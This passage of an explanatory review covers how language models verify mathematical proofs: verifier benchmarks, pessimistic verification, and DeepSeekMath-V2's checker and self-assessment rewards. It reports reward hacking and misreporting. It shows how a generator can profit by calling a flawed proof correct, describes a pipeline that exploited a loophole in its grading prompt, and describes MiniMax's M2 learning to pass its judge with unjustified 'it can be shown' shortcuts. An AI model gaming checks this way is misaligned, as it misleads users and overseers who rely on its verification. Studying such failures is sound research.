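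Gemini caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so part of the reason must be that Gemini's mistakes are hard for any reader to spot.

### University-level proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate and doctoral exams, textbooks and a student contest. To make the test hard, the researchers favoured proofs on which one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave different verdicts across repeated checks. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on a random sample.

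Experts with doctoral-level training read every proof to the end, because the first error in a proof is often not the fatal one. They distinguished fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. A checker had to give a verdict and its reasons, and gpt-oss-120b compared those reasons with the experts' analysis. The gpt-oss-120b assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1, verdict only | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason (%) | Balanced F1, with reasons |
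|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

The best score was 65.1 when the scoring counted the models' reasons. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections, so an author who followed its comments might have fixed the wrong step.

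The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Claude accepted almost every valid proof but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter and rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for reasons such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. It still accepted 112 invalid proofs, missing faulty reasoning in 74 of them and a structural fault, such as an incomplete argument, in 25.

Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to write proofs with their ability to check them on 31 doctoral-level problems. Across 11 models, better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). Their balanced F1 scores were hardly any better (a rank correlation of 0.21), because they also tended to reject more of the valid proofs.

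The researchers then trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a checker, using about 2,000 expert annotations. The reward depended on both its verdict and whether its reasons matched the experts'. Most of the difficult annotated proofs were invalid, and training on them made the model reject too many proofs. It caught 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. After the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples, it caught 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones.

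The finished system runs this checker eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it reached a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 and 61.5 for the untrained model. These scores count only verdicts, so the 82.1 cannot be compared with the 65.1 on the full benchmark. The paper claims success only on unseen proofs, and the training data may have included other proofs of the same problems.

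Marking a proof is harder than accepting or rejecting it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions that experts marked from 0 to 7. The study measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with a heavier penalty for large differences. Two experts agreed at 0.76. The best of 14 models reached 0.53 without a reference solution, and all of them stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The text around a planted error reads like an official solution, which may make the error harder to spot than one a model makes naturally.

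A checker can score well without following the mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained a tiny classifier on numerical summaries of the proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues had collected. It reached 75.3% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.6%. The classifier could exploit the fact that models usually fail at geometry, and that OpenAI's models, which wrote more of the valid proofs, separate sections with a row of dashes.

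### What better prompts recover

Checkers are able to find some of the faults they miss. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on human-graded Olympiad proofs. Each model judged every proof three times without seeing a reference solution. The researchers measured balanced accuracy and consistency (the share of proofs that got the same verdict all three times).

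Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small gap for models of such different sizes. The gap in consistency was wider, at up to 25 points. A consistent checker isn't necessarily a good one, since it may miss the same flaw every time. An inconsistent checker may be easier to improve, because it can already catch the flaws that it sometimes misses.

Most of the accuracy gap came from false acceptances. The smaller models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues describe two ways gpt-oss-120B accepted a flawed proof. In one case, it repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In the other, it identified a missing justification, made one up and accepted the proof. Any checker has to fill small gaps when reading a proof in prose, but the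 proof's author should have filled this one.

A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading reduced false acceptances to almost none in most models, but the models also rejected many valid proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and revise prompts for gpt-oss-120B so that at least one prompt would expose the real error in each of 140 invalid proofs. Twelve prompts together exposed the error in 137 of them, and the strictest prompt alone exposed it in 108. One prompt uses the gap-filling habit by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repair.

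The figure of 137 overstates what these prompts would find in new proofs, because the search used the same 140 proofs throughout. One prompt includes a warning about false claims about what remains after removing an edge from a star-shaped graph. That looks like a fault from a particular proof, although the instructions were to write general prompts. Some of the prompts also led to the rejection of over a third of valid proofs.

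A second search, intended for everyday use, produced a set of 12 checks: five runs of a general grading prompt and one run each of seven specialised prompts. The system accepts a proof if at least eight checks accept it. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, although the search had used only gpt-oss-120B. The smaller model could therefore find many more flaws than it did with a single general prompt, but this required 12 calls per proof.

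### Writing out every step

Sun's method directs a checker's attention in a more demanding way, by having a model expand each step into a fuller derivation. The model first splits the proof into the smallest steps that make a logical claim and marks each one "open". A step becomes "verified" only when its expansion is complete, every outside result in it has a proof or a precise source, and the model has confirmed that each of those results applies in this setting.

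To mark a step "flawed", the model must produce a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then re-examines the fault to check that it is not just a matter of wording or convention. The system accepts the proof when every step is verified, and rejects it when the model confirms a flaw or when five rounds in a row bring no progress. A step that the model cannot justify therefore eventually leads to rejection, even if nobody has shown that the step is wrong.

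Sun tested methods for finding faults on 21 proofs of research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, with three runs per method. A rejection counted only if the checker also identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
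| Codex 5.4, Sun's method | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The full method caught one invalid proof that all the other methods accepted, but it also rejected a valid proof that was accepted when the model just read one sentence at a time, without the record-keeping. Both methods gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. Sun suspects that it had seen published discussions of these problems, which is plausible but hard to test.

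The three valid proofs that Sun's method rejected relied on unwritten conventions among specialists. One concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group. Researchers in that field assume that such a group is linear (that it can be written as a group of matrices), but the general definition does not require this. The model did not add the assumption, so it could not complete the step.

Step-by-step checking can also lower accuracy. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had a model judge each step separately and accept a proof only if every step passed. The proofs it accepted were more often valid, but it rejected so many valid ones that its overall accuracy fell. Even if a checker wrongly flags only one sound step in 100, it accepts a valid 30-step proof just 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

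### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

Pessimistic verification applies the same all-or-nothing rule to repeated checks of a whole proof. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that models often miss a flaw but seldom object without good reason, so one objection should outweigh several approvals.

Suppose eight independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching the flaw in an invalid proof and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a valid one. At least one check catches the flaw with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A valid proof passes all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

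A majority vote over the eight checks would catch fewer invalid proofs than a single check does, because at least five checks would have to object, and this happens for only about 6% of invalid proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Olympiad proofs, where majority voting barely changed the results but the pessimistic rule kept improving them as they added checks.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to see. Suppose instead that the checker can never see the flaw in 40% of the invalid proofs and catches the flaw in the others half the time. One check still catches 30% of the flaws on average (0.6 × 0.5). Eight checks catch 59.8% (0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁸)), and no number of checks can catch more than 60%. The table compares the two cases, in percentages, when 30% of all proofs are valid.

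| Checks | Valid proofs accepted | Flaws caught, all visible | Accepted proofs that are valid, all visible | Flaws caught, 40% invisible | Accepted proofs that are valid, 40% invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 30 | 37 | 30 | 37 |
| 4 | 81 | 76 | 59 | 56 | 44 |
| 8 | 66 | 94 | 83 | 60 | 41 |
| 16 | 44 | 99.7 | 98 | 60 | 32 |

In the last column, an accepted proof becomes less trustworthy as the number of checks grows from 4 to 16. The first 4 checks find nearly every flaw that the checks can find, while later checks keep rejecting valid proofs through false alarms.

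In practice, repeated checks are far from independent. In Kong and colleagues' system, the eight-check rule raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. Independent checks with the same starting rates would have caught nearly every invalid proof but accepted only 19% of the valid ones. Evidently the checks mostly repeated each other, so the extra checks caught few additional invalid proofs and rejected few additional valid ones. The 15% of invalid proofs that passed all eight checks had flaws that this checker could never, or almost never, detect. The same limit applies to larger searches such as the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, which runs 64 checks on each proof.

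Using several different models helps less than one might expect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checkers, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges count as only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same errors.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard Olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking a majority vote over five judgements did not help, and providing a reference solution did not fix the problem either. A majority vote can hide a single correct objection, so the result does not show that all five judgements missed the flaws.

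One way to make checks less alike is to have each one examine a different part of the proof. In the progressive version of Huang, Tang and colleagues' method, a model first checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so only proofs that pass the earlier checks get a closer reading. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini caught 84% of invalid proofs, compared with about 68% in a single reading, but it accepted 86% of valid proofs instead of 92%. For the same amount of checking, this version generally did better than repeated checks of the whole proof.

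Some of the rejected proofs that had been labeled valid contained errors. The researchers reviewed cases in which a model had rejected a proof that human graders had given full marks. The model had found a critical error that the graders missed in 8 of 10 cases from Gemini 3 Pro and 9 of 20 from GPT-5, but in only 1 of 20 from the small Qwen3-30B-A3B, which mostly made baseless objections. The researchers had read the models' objections and were evaluating their own method, so they may have been generous to the models. Even so, the human grades are probably no longer accurate enough to measure how often the strongest checkers reject valid proofs.

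The study also had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the six problems of the 2025 IMO, check its own proofs and revise them until they passed its checks. Human graders marked the results out of 42.

| Method | Score | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive checks | 22 | 985,000 |

Most of the improvement came from one problem, whose score rose from 0 to 7 points with progressive checks. The score on another fell from 6 to 4. This was a single run on six problems, with no comparison between checking and using the same number of tokens on new attempts. Still, the result suggests that a model can find and repair some serious faults in its own proofs without an answer key.

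### Mistakes in published papers

A mathematician who uses a model to look for mistakes can tolerate false alarms, because a specific objection is easy to check. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. Some of the theorems had counterexamples as stated.

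One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own paper from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pointed out that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, and added that the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. A co-author had found the same mistake a few months earlier.

If a model reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a reader can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Five correct flags are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If one flag in five were false, five flags in a row would still all be correct about a third of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

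## How is a model trained to check its own proof before answering?

Better prompts and repeated checks bring out skill that a model already has, while training can add skill and reward the model for using it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at this, using a method named SCoRe. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each competition problem twice, and was asked in between to correct any error. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answers to 41.4% on the second.

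Training on examples of corrections mostly taught the model to change very little. Plain reinforcement learning had the same effect, because a model can earn full reward by writing its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer and a matching penalty for replacing a right one with a wrong one. After this training, 60.0% of first answers and 64.4% of second answers were right. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after, while the share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%.

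SCoRe's rewards came from an answer key, so the method cannot train a model on problems that ask for a proof. In DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced the answer key with a trained checker. They used the checker to train a generator, which had to write each proof and then grade it.

### A checker trained on experts' scores

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from contest pages on the website Art of Problem Solving. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first drafts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored each proof in a random sample 0, 0.5 or 1 on the scale from the first section.

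The checker reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It describes any faults and ends with a score, and its reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here, s is the experts' score and s′ is the checker's. R_format is 1 if the response contains certain fixed phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. A checker that scores a fatally flawed proof 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5, and one that scores it 1 receives 0.

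This reward treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad. Suppose that, among proofs that the checker cannot distinguish, 60% are perfect and 40% are fatally flawed. Giving them all a score of 1 earns an average reward of 0.6, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a score of 0 earns 0.4. The checker does best by accepting them all, including the 40% that are wrong. The reward does not encourage extra caution, so that has to come from running the checker many times.

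### A second checker for invented faults

The reward also doesn't depend on the checker's comments about the proof, so the checker could receive the full reward even if those comments described invented faults (see the first section). Such comments would be useless to a generator for repairing its proof.

The remedy was a second checker, which the paper calls a meta-verifier. Experts scored a set of the first checker's analyses for quality, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the second checker to predict those scores. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became a third factor in the first checker's reward:

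R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

An analysis that reports only invented faults now gets no credit, even if the score it assigns is correct. An analysis that mixes real and invented faults gets at most half credit.

With this reward, the second checker's average rating of the first checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and the first checker predicted experts' scores as accurately as before. The increase shows that the first checker learned to write analyses the second checker rates highly, which is weaker evidence of better analyses than new ratings from experts would have been.

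The second checker checks only the faults that the analysis reports. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. The penalty for missing a fault therefore comes entirely from R_score, which depends on whether the experts noticed the fault.

The checker also gets no extra reward for finding every fault. If a proof has four fatal faults, a checker that describes one of them and gives a score of 0 can get full reward. Adding a doubtful complaint can't raise that reward and could halve it. This favours short lists of safe objections, so exposing every fault in a generator's proof may take several analyses or several rounds of revision. Kong and colleagues later used a related reward for their university-level checker.

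In the last step of this stage, the researchers trained the first checker on the second checker's data as well, so that one model could do both jobs.

### Rewarding an admitted failure

At first, the generator's reward was the checker's score for its proof. This generator could improve a proof when it received the checker's comments. But when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws.

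The paper does not report how often this happened. The behavior resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured for errors in a model's own reply. Poor checking skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's generator starts as a copy of the trained checker.

The researchers therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof Y and then an analysis Z of that proof, in the same form as the checker's analyses and ending in a score s′. The checker scores the proof, and the second checker's task of reviewing an analysis now applies to Z. The reward is

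R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

R_Y is the checker's score s for the proof, and R_score is again 1 − |s′ − s|. The table gives the total reward when the format is perfect and the analysis gets full marks for quality.

| Checker's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 0 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
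| 0.5 (minor faults) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A wrong proof earns 0 if the generator rates it as correct and 0.24 if the generator rates it as wrong. A correct proof that the generator rates as correct earns 1. The entries for proofs that the generator rates too low are upper limits, because justifying the low rating would usually require an invented or exaggerated fault, which would lower R_meta.

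On the Putnam problem from the first section, this reward distinguishes responses that a final-answer reward would score the same. Claude's response, with one failed triple and a claim about every n ≥ 2, would earn 0 if the checker noticed the gap. A response that found n = 1 and said the rest remained unproved would earn 0.24. The full proof with an accurate self-assessment would earn 1. A model also has no reason to write bad proofs on purpose and then admit it, because even a correct proof with a worthless self-assessment earns 0.76.

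The small reward for admitting failure matters most on problems that the model cannot solve. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses the same type of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which compares several attempts at one problem. If all 16 attempts fail and earn 0, the model learns nothing because the rewards are all equal. If the model instead admits failure in four of the 16 and earns 0.24 for each, the average reward is 0.06, and R1-Zero's scoring rule gives the four honest attempts about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. These scores are the same as in the earlier example with four right answers out of 16, because the rule divides by the spread of the rewards. Training can therefore push towards honesty on problems the model cannot solve as strongly as it pushes towards right answers on other problems.

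But a model does not need to be very confident in its proof to gain by claiming it is correct. Let p be the probability that the checker will find the proof correct. Ignoring half marks, a claim of correctness earns 0.24p on average from the self-assessment. A report of a fatal fault earns 0.24(1 − p)q, where q is the probability that the reported fault is real if the proof is flawed. If the model can always name the real fault (q = 1), it does better to claim correctness whenever p is above one half. If it names the real fault only half the time, the threshold drops to one third. A model that has good reason to suspect its proof but cannot locate the flaw can therefore earn more by calling the proof correct.

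The generator's instructions include the scoring rules and tell the model to keep fixing its proof until it can make no further progress. The model may give the proof a score of 1 only if it can find no fault. The instructions describe a wrong proof presented as correct as the worst possible response and warn that cheating will be penalized. They also forbid citing a result from a paper without proving it, which is a common way to hide a gap.

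In this setup, the generator does much of its checking before it answers. If it finds a fault in its draft, it gets a reward of 0.24 for reporting the fault or up to 1 for repairing it, so the reward favours repairing the fault when the generator can.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to see, and the checker needs new examples to keep up. Experts found this labelling slow, so the researchers first gave them several of the checker's analyses of each proof to review. They then noticed that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and automated the whole procedure:

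- The checker analyses each proof n times.
- The second checker reviews every analysis that reports a fault, m times over. The analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it.
- If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
- If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the data.

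Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and five analyses find no fault, one gives a score of 0.5 and two give 0. If the reviews confirm both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0, although most analyses found no fault. If they confirm only one of the two, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but give no figures.

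The procedure is a form of pessimistic verification and has the same limit. If the checker can never detect the flaw in a proof, the procedure labels the proof 1, and the next round of training rewards the checker for accepting that flaw. In the example from the previous section, 30 of 100 proofs are valid and the checker can't detect the flaws in 40% of the other 70, so the procedure would give 28 flawed proofs the same label as the 30 valid ones. The true share of flawed proofs that the checker can't detect may be far lower than 40%, but only people or an unrelated checker could measure it.

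Each round of training covered proof checking first, then proof writing. Before the next round, the researchers trained one model on selected outputs of both kinds to combine the two skills.

### Revising a proof and searching for one

A hard proof may not fit in a single response, which can be up to 128,000 tokens for this model. The generator then often reports that its proof is incomplete but has no room left to fix it. The researchers give it the proof and its own analysis and ask for a better version. This repeats until the generator gives itself a perfect score or reaches a limit of up to eight attempts.

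They tested this on the 31 problems of the 2024 IMO shortlist, with 32 separate chains of revision per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. They also used the generator's own scores to pick one proof per problem from the 32 chains, and these proofs did much better than the average. That difference is a generation-verification gap, which is small or absent in many models, as described in earlier sections.

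For the hardest problems, the system runs a much larger search. It starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks in total. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. The model writes a revised proof from each proof-analysis pair and adds it to the pool. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds.

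In this search, a single model, the final generator, writes and checks every proof. Each check is a separate task, so the model judges the proof without seeing the working that led to it. The search therefore counts as self-checking by the definition in the first section, but it differs from the self-assessment at the end of a response, which the reward trained directly.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum usage per problem at 64,000 model calls and 8 billion tokens, which cost about $3,000. That number of calls corresponds to 64 checks on each of 64 proofs for 16 rounds. The real maximum could be higher, since 64 proofs with eight analyses each would produce 512 revised proofs per round, all of which need checking.

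### The contest results of 2025

Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each contest problem.

| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results were good enough for gold medals. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. It solved A1, the equation on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken its shortcut. The comparison with contestants favors the model, which could write and check thousands of drafts. All three sets of problems had also been public for months when the paper appeared, so some solutions may have been in the model's training data.

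DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a collection of 60 problems from researchers at Google DeepMind. The model scored 99.0% on the 30 basic problems and 61.9% on the 30 advanced ones. The version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold standard at the 2025 IMO scored 89.0% and 65.7%.

Other systems passed these results within months. Google DeepMind's Aletheia scored 91.9% on the advanced problems, according to a March 2026 leaderboard reproduced in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Dang and colleagues reached 87.6% with an automatic grader, using Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of about $9 a problem.

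Researchers have also applied the method to other models. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2-Speciale, with the same proof data and reward method. Yang and colleagues applied the generate, check and revise search to a much smaller Nvidia model, which solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO. A co-author who had won an IMO gold medal graded most of the solutions, but a language model graded the one for Problem 2 because its long calculations were hard for a person to verify.

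### What the self-assessment measures

Shao and colleagues conclude that their generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones, which they call self-awareness. The evidence for this ability is weaker than the evidence that the whole system finds correct proofs.

Training rewards the generator for giving its own proof the same score the checker gives it. The generator therefore learns to predict the checker's score, which reflects the proof's quality only when the checker is right. Suppose the checker misses a fatal gap and gives the proof full marks, but the generator finds the gap. The generator receives a reward of 0.76 if it reports the gap and gives itself 0, but 1 if it claims the proof is perfect. This discourages it from admitting faults that the checker has missed.

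The revision experiment has a related weakness, because the final checker supplied the scores for both the rising averages and the generator's picks, by majority vote over 32 analyses. The generator had been trained to write proofs that this line of checkers accepts and to predict their verdicts, so higher scores could reflect better mathematics or faults that are harder for the checker to detect. The same problem applies to a test on 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics. DeepSeek's own checker judged that test, and neither rival had been trained to write proofs it accepts.

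Yang and colleagues had V3.2-Speciale, a related checker, grade DeepSeekMath-V2's published proofs for the advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench 64 times each. Its scores averaged 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from human experts, which gives a rough idea of how much such a checker can overrate proofs. The benchmark's grading prompt includes a reference solution and a marking scheme, which the checker in DeepSeek's revision experiment did not have.

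A stricter rule, which gave zero to any proof that received a zero in at least one of the 64 gradings, lowered the score to 57.7%, much closer to the human figure. The researchers chose this rule after seeing how far off the average was. The result still suggests that a single harsh grade often contained information that averaging hid, as Huang, Tang and colleagues had argued for pessimistic verification.

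Yang and colleagues' own revision results are inconclusive. Their model's score on the advanced problems rose from 40.7% in the first round to 53.4% in the fifth, but the judge, V3.2-Speciale, had also written the example proofs and checks used to train their model.

Humans graded the contest proofs, which avoids this circularity. Their grades show that a model can find correct solutions to very hard problems by searching through its own proofs, without an answer key or another model. Choosing at random among flawed drafts would not have produced those solutions, so the model's checks must distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones better than chance.

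The grades are less informative about how often the model is wrong when it accepts its own proof. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the generator typically identified the genuine faults. Only four problems in the three contests were not fully solved. A better measure would be the share of proofs passing all 64 checks that experts then rejected, which the paper does not report. The advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench would have been a good place to measure this, since the model lost more than a third of the points there.

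A pipeline that Huang and Yang built in 2025 shows why that share matters. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro revises its proofs until it accepts them itself. Dang and colleagues report that for 28 of the 30 advanced problems, the pipeline produced a proof that its internal grader gave full marks in five separate readings, yet most of these proofs were completely wrong. Human experts gave the pipeline 24% overall. This happened partly because the model had come to exploit a loophole in the grading prompt.

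Dang and colleagues call this state a cognitive well. Repeated revision removes the faults that the grader can detect and leaves a wrong proof that both roles of the model accept. A larger search is more likely to produce such a proof. If one in 200 flawed drafts has a flaw that the grader cannot detect, a round with 512 independent flawed drafts has a 92% chance of containing at least one such draft.

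DeepSeekMath-V2 is better protected than that pipeline because its developers trained the checker on experts' scores and kept retraining it on the generator's latest proofs. Dang and colleagues chose a different defence, in which their system takes the doubtful claims out of a proof and gives each one, along with its negation, to a fresh copy of the model as a new problem. If the copy proves the negation, the system has a concrete reason to abandon the argument, without relying on a reader to notice the fault in context.

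It is also unclear how much the 24% of the reward given for self-assessment contributed. Shao and colleagues do not compare their generator with one trained only on the checker's score for the proof. Others would find that comparison hard to run because, as Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano*, the training data are not public and the process needs human judgement at several stages.

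A model with 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion, first learned from 7,500 of the larger model's proofs, including incorrect ones. It then trained on rewards from a separate grader, a small OpenAI model that marked each proof out of 7 using a scheme Gemini 3 Pro had written for that problem. The reward did not depend on how accurately the model assessed its own proofs. The model scored 40% on the full IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could summarise and extend its work over up to 2 million tokens. A model can therefore learn to write much better proofs without being rewarded for judging them, so DeepSeekMath-V2's contest scores alone cannot show what its self-assessment training added.

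## Does self-checking remove bad steps or only polish them?

Training a model to pass a check may lead it to write fewer invalid steps, or to write invalid steps that the checker is less likely to notice. Either can also happen without training, when a model revises a proof until it finds no more errors. Both effects raise the share of proofs that the checker accepts, so a higher share is not enough to determine which one occurred.

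The imaginary checker from the first section accepts 90% of valid proofs and 60% of invalid ones. At first, 30 of a model's 100 proofs are valid and the checker accepts 69. After training, it accepts 78. The table gives two possible explanations for the increase.

| | Before | After, if training removed bad steps | After, if training polished them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 30 | 60 | 30 |
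| Share of invalid proofs accepted | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Proofs accepted | 69 | 78 | 78 |
| Valid share of accepted proofs | 39% | 69% | 35% |

To find out whether self-checking removes bad steps or only polishes them, independent graders have to mark proofs from several stages of training or revision. If the share they find valid rises along with the share the checker accepts, checking is removing bad steps. If the checker accepts more proofs while the share of valid ones stays flat or falls, checking is only polishing them. Both can happen at once, in which case the share of valid proofs rises, but so does the share of invalid proofs that the checker accepts.

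The graders must not share the checker's weaknesses, so the test takes a lot of work. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind the evaluation platform MathArena graded models on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad (USAMO). Models from three companies graded each solution and then revised their scores, and the lowest score counted. The team then reviewed every solution by hand. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a panel of three models instead, but compares its verdicts with those of experts on medical and science answers. The panel's unanimous "not met" verdicts matched the experts' fail labels with an F1 of about 80 out of 100. Such a panel can reveal a large gap between acceptance and quality but may miss a small one.

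### How M2 learned to please its judge

The Chinese company MiniMax describes polishing in unusual detail in a blog post (MiniMax's *MaxProof*) and in a paper of the same name (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026). While developing its M2 models, MiniMax trained one to write proofs and rewarded it with scores from a single judge, a language model that compared each proof with a marking scheme. The scores looked good for several hundred rounds of training.

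MiniMax then compared the judge's scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 out of 1 from the judge but at most 0.3 from the scorer had risen from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs had also changed in appearance:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the written proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Opens with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
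| Opens with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Numbered step headings and sections titled "Verification" spread to 70–80% of proofs, including some where they made no mathematical sense. At the hardest points, the model wrote "it can be shown" or "after simplification" instead of giving the derivation. These phrases are illogical shortcuts, like Claude's "careful examination" of the Putnam equation. According to MiniMax, people spotted the shortcuts easily, but the judge sometimes gave such proofs high marks. The text around the gap was correct and contained the keywords from the marking scheme.

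The 8.0% includes only the most blatant cases, so it would exclude a proof that got a perfect score from the judge and 0.5 from the independent scorer. Sawant (2026), summarizing the paper, writes that the judge gave perfect scores 99% of the time while an independent judge gave the same proofs an average of 0.55. That average is consistent with the 8.0% if most of the proofs were mediocre rather than worthless. Neither figure rules out some real progress along the way, but MiniMax concluded that the model's mathematics was not really improving.

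M2's judge was an outside model, so this case shows what can happen when a model is trained against a checker, not what self-checking does by itself. It is still relevant to systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, whose training also rewards proofs for passing a check. A model that only revises its proofs faces less pressure to satisfy the checker, because its parameters do not adapt to it. But revision can also end in a proof that passes the check without being valid, as Dang and colleagues found with their "cognitive wells".

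### A stricter judge for M3

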